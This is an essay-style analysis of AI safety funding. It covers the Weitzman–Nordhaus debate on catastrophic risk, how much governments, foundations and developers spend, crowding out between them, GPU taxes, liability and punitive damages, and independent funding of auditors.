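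His most useful objection for a funder is that the theorem doesn't show what any policy would achieve. If an asteroid is too big to deflect, the expected loss may be enormous, but spending money to deflect it would not be worthwhile. Similarly, a very high estimate of AI risk doesn't show that a particular grant would reduce that risk.

Using the value of a statistical life avoids the infinite loss because it puts a finite dollar value on each death. At $10 million per life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Removing a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing them all is worth $330,000, and spending $10 trillion to remove the risk is justified only if the chance is above about 1 in 330. The Australian Treasury lecture, which cites Weitzman, notes that Jones's large budgets don't rely on the dismal theorem.

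Weitzman accepted that nobody would really pay an unlimited amount, but he replied that any cap on the loss is somewhat arbitrary and that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. He thought only half a dozen or so other potential catastrophes were comparable to climate change, including runaway computer systems. He said each might deserve its own rough calculation, so the existence of other dangers was no reason to ignore climate change.

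He also argued that uncertainty should make people more cautious. If two equally credible experts disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance, the owner shouldn't toss a coin, because going without insurance could cost her far more than buying it needlessly. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should plan for the average, about 5%, which is well above a typical guess of "somewhere around 1%".

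Nordhaus conceded that extreme possibilities are sometimes very important and that analysts must take care to include them. The two economists largely agreed on this point, and it is a good reason to take AI risk seriously even if a catastrophe is unlikely. But nobody can promise a funder how much safety her money will buy, whereas an insurance policy specifies what the insurer will pay. Caution therefore supports spending on research into which safety measures work, but it gives much less guidance on how large the whole budget should be.

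## Who should pay: taxpayers, donors or AI developers

People who agree on how much to spend on AI safety could still disagree about who should pay. Governments, foundations and AI developers all fund some of the work now, but their spending figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

### What each of them spends

The British government's 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years, allotted £240 million to the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £120 million from October 2026 is additional. The institute's American counterpart, until recently named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.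 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings the American centre's funding to $15 million this year, and estimates that the British institute gets almost six times as much. The two estimates of the British budget roughly agree.

Some of this money has little to do with catastrophic risk. Kyle (2025), then the British minister in charge, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's concerns include fraud and child sexual abuse. UKRI, which oversees Britain's research councils, will spend £1.6 billion over four years on AI research in general. American agencies committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*. That is 720 times the American centre's regular budget, but it doesn't measure safety spending.

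The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest whose figures are partly guesses, is the fullest recent overview of foundation funding. The table draws on it, except for Coefficient's grant and the figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

| Funder | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $160 million, July 2026 | One grant, to Resolution |
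| Longview Philanthropy | $177 million, first half of 2026 | Its own AI grants and those it recommended to other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion, planned for 2026 | All its causes, including life sciences |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million, 2026 | All its causes, including animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million, 2025 | All its causes, with 86% going to AI |

Adding these up would give a misleading total because Longview mainly advises other donors, so two funders may report the same gift. Coefficient is by far the largest funder in the field, and its giving is expected to more than double in 2026, according to the bulletin. For comparison, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) repeats an unsourced estimate that global spending on AI safety was just over $100 million in 2024.

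*A genealogy of AI safety* claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It counts public funders in Britain, America, Canada, Australia and the European Union. That lead may not have lasted, since Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is about twice the British institute's annual budget. The paper also finds about $268 million of investment in safety start-ups, but investors expect to make a profit on that money.

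Developers pay for testing and safeguards on their own systems, but they don't publish spending totals based on a common definition of safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it.

Gifts in kind are also hard to value. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government contributes £100 million in cash. A credit with a list price of £100 may cost the company much less to provide, and it gets scientists used to the company's products.

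### The case for taxes

A tax ends free riding within a country because everyone has to contribute. Britain's extra £120 million comes to only about £1.74 per resident, and the American centre costs each American only 3 cents a year. Richer people are generally willing to pay more for safety, and they also pay more tax, so each person's share of the cost is roughly in line with their benefit.

A government can't tax the foreigners who benefit from its spending, and each government has a reason to wait for others to pay. Government priorities also change more often than research programmes can adapt. The American centre's director lost his job in April 2026, four days after starting, and his successor left within months. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models.

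The centre's budget had by then been $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee unanimously approved a bill offering $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Republicans then hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met in January that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). An agency with such an uncertain budget can't easily promise a researcher a job for ten years. It also competes with AI companies for staff, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the people it needs could easily earn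 more in the private sector.

Politicians also tend to pay after a scare. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that the British announcement followed security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Funding prompted by scares may work well for dangers preceded by several small incidents, but it would come too late for a danger that arrives without warning.

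Some taxpayers would have to fund AI safety even though they think the danger is imaginary. Pacifists pay for armies, and most people accept this because pacifists had a vote and the army protects them too. The same argument justifies spending on AI safety if voters have chosen it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. The preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large, and respondents in Brazil slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

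Support for rules is only indirect evidence that people would pay, because respondents may think that rules, unlike taxes, cost them nothing. Voters do seem to care about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But some of them may have been worried about a nearby data centre and have no interest in alignment research.

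### The case for philanthropy

Foundations funded AI safety research for years before any government had an institute for it. In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, the political theorist Rob Reich gives a general argument for such funding. Foundations do not have to please customers, as companies do, or voters, as politicians do, so they can pay for long, risky experiments whose benefits may take decades to appear. A government can take over the experiments that work, and the public loses much less on those that fail than it would have on a national programme.

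The argument for philanthropy applies unusually well to AI safety. The people with the most at stake include foreigners and future generations, who can't vote in the countries where developers work. Donors can spend money on their behalf without first winning an election. They can also fund ideas that sound absurd at the time, as AI safety did to many people in 2015.

Reich regards foundations as an exercise of power by the rich, and thinks a democracy should accept them only if they use their freedom well. Other taxpayers also pay for part of foundations' work. If a donor would have owed 35% tax on $100, giving it away costs her $65, and the treasury loses $35 that elected politicians could have spent.

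A deeper objection, from Emma Saunders-Hastings's *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is that even generous and effective giving can put some people in a position to run other people's lives. In AI safety, a researcher who disagrees with the largest funder may have few other places to apply, and so may keep quiet. Funders also influence public debate. Transformer, whose article argues that the American centre lacks money and authority, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Readers can allow for that, and the case for a bigger budget may still be right, but people who would rather spend the money on something else rarely have a news outlet funded by a billionaire's foundation.

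Donors can reply that they force nobody to do anything. If Resolution publishes a useful method, developers are free to ignore it, and a government that dislikes Coefficient's priorities can fund different ones. This is a good defence of technical research, but a weaker one of work that aims to change laws, because those laws will bind people who had no say in the donor's choice. Having several independent funders would help more than having one with good intentions. Some donors also give up part of their control. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on recommendations from part-time evaluators.

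A separate worry is that some of the money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. If that stake were worth $100 billion, a safety rule that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1 billion, as much as it plans to give away in 2026. Its staff might honestly believe that the rule was a bad idea, and outsiders could not tell whether the stake had influenced them. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient's giving, both invested early in OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

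Tallinn's record is evidence that a financial interest in AI doesn't always determine what a donor supports. According to the bulletin, his priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost AI companies money. It also seems fitting for people who profit from AI to pay to make it safer. The conflict of interest matters most when the work might show that a company should stop. A foundation with AI shares can fund vaccines or disease monitoring without much suspicion, but somebody else should pay for research evaluating the models of the company whose shares it holds.

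### Does one payer's money replace another's?

Crowding out is a fall in one party's spending because another party has spent. In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that, under certain conditions, it can be complete. Let *w* be a donor's income, *t* the tax she pays for AI safety, *g* her voluntary gift to it, and *o* what everyone else spends on it. What she has left for herself, *x*, and total safety spending, *S*, are then

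x = w − t − g and S = g + t + o

Suppose she has been giving $1 million, and the government now taxes her $200,000 and spends it on the same research. If she cuts her gift to $800,000, *x* and *S* are unchanged. She preferred that combination to every other one she could afford, and she can still afford the same ones, so she will choose it again, and the tax will not increase total spending on the research.

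Public spending displaces donations dollar for dollar only if the tax falls on people who already give and takes no more than they were giving. Taxing people who give nothing raises total spending, but perhaps by less than the amount of the tax. For example, a donor with an income of $10 million might want total safety spending to equal a fifth of the sum of her income and what others spend on safety. If nobody else pays, she gives $2 million. If the government spends $1 million of other people's taxes, she wants a total of $2.2 million and cuts her gift to $1.2 million, so the public money adds only $200,000. Once public spending passes $2.5 million, she gives nothing, and each further dollar adds a full dollar to the total. In a field that depends on one large donor, a small public budget may therefore add little, while a large one may add a great deal.

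James Andreoni's theory of warm-glow giving, published in 1989 and 1990, predicts less displacement. He assumed that donors care about the total and also get satisfaction from their own gifts. Paying a tax doesn't provide that satisfaction, so the donor in the first example would lose some of it by cutting her gift to $800,000. She might instead cut it to $900,000, and the tax would then add $100,000 to the total. In an experiment he reported in 1993, voluntary contributions fell by about 71% of the compulsory amount.

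Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in 2011 and found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising. A government could therefore limit the problem by requiring the safety organisations it funds to keep raising money from private donors.

None of these studies covered foundations that have already set money aside for good causes. If public spending leads Coefficient to spend $10 million less on AI safety, it will probably spend the money on another good cause, such as malaria nets or pandemic prevention. The world may therefore lose little, even though AI safety loses that $10 million. A taxpayer who thought she was paying for AI safety could still fairly complain that her taxes had in effect funded malaria nets.

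Donations can also displace public money. If a foundation offers to pay for a laboratory that officials had already put in their budget, the Treasury can spend the money elsewhere. Donors can reduce this risk by funding work that officials have refused to fund, or by promising to match new public money. Developers may also cut their own testing when somebody else does it for free. Transformer reports that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. The public benefits from that work, but British taxpayers may also be saving two rich American companies part of the cost of testing their products.

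Public money sometimes attracts private money. Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, began with over £15 million from an international coalition, according to the UK government. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund later grew to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Public funding seems to have drawn in private funding here rather than displaced it, but we can't tell from the totals whether OpenAI would otherwise have spent its £5.6 million on its own alignment research.

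### Making developers pay

Many people would say that whoever creates a danger should pay to reduce it. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on, and spend the revenue on safety research. If companies bought $400 billion of these chips in a year, a 0.25% tax would raise $1 billion, the amount Shulman and Thornley allow each year for American work on AI safety and governance. Few companies make the chips, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect. Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers, who would then pay for part of the risk their use of AI creates.

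A tax on chips is much better at raising money than at making developers careful. A hospital that uses a chip to read X-rays would pay as much as a company that uses one to train a dangerous model. A developer would pay the same after adding a safety test, so the tax gives it no reason to add one. Safety researchers would also have to pay unless the government exempted them, and an exemption would lead companies to describe more of their work as safety research. A high tax in one country could also drive data centres abroad. These are reasons to keep the rate low and rely on something else to change developers' behaviour.

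Liability is the traditional way to make companies pay for the damage they cause, and it gives them a reason to take precautions that cost less than the damage they would be expected to prevent. But no company can pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A court could take at most $500 billion, so the developer's expected liability is only $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the whole risk. If the disaster would kill everyone, the expected liability is zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

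In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been much worse, courts should award punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, to cover the larger risk the company took. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while someone could still collect the money.

Weil's proposal works best for fairly small risks of catastrophe, or for systems that have many minor accidents to spread the cost across. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, and counting only Americans, the risk of killing everyone has an expected cost of $3.3 billion. Since the accident has only a 10% chance of happening, the court would have to award $33 billion in punitive damages when it did to cover that expected cost. If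 the chance of killing everyone were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $3.3 trillion, which would again bankrupt the company.

American law would also be an obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than about nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and punitive damages of $33 billion would be 330 times compensation of $100 million. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. And if no smaller accident came before a disaster, the lawsuit meant to make the developer careful would never happen.

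Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion deaths. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both penalties are too small to deter a company that could avoid a $33 billion award by staying silent. The federal government has no such rule yet, though a White House task force will consider requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

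### Who pays the auditor?

Mandatory audits could uncover some of what companies would rather not report. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it, and the law now in force doesn't require them. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would make frontier developers hire a licensed auditor, but according to Transformer, they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

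Under the White House accord of September 2026, six AI companies promised to do something similar voluntarily. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company will set technical controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The companies bear the cost, which seems fair. But the government doesn't appoint the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, and that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

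An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

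AI audits could work the same way, with developers paying into a common fund and a public body choosing the auditors. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can measure smoke with a probe in a chimney, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model would resist human control. Independence makes auditors honest about what they find, but they would still lack such a test. Still, the accord lacks even this protection, and rivals that never signed it face no audit.

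### Matching the payer to the work

Developers should pay for safeguards on their own systems and for outside checks on them. They know their systems best, they earn the profits, and the cost of making a product safe belongs in its price. They can pay for the checks without choosing who does them. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, which can't withhold the money if they dislike its decisions. If six AI companies equally split the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants for the American centre, each would pay about $17 million. A regulator funded by fees may still come to favour the industry that pays them, so Congress should set the regulator's budget.

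Taxes are a better way to fund work that no single developer should control or has much reason to do. Governments can test, without giving the details to a private company, whether a model helps people build weapons, and only governments can ban a product based on the results. Disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment also belong in public budgets, since they protect everyone from natural pandemics too. Taxpayers, donors and developers can all fund shared alignment research, as they do in the Alignment Project, provided that developers don't decide which results researchers may publish.

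Donors do the most good by funding work that taxpayers and developers won't. They can support a new field before officials have heard of it, pay for research in countries whose governments can't afford it, and check whether public institutes are doing their jobs. They can also take over when politics interrupts public work. If a government stops its testers from publishing, for example, a foundation could pay independent researchers to run and publish tests. But developers would still control access to unreleased models, and only a law could require them to give those researchers access.
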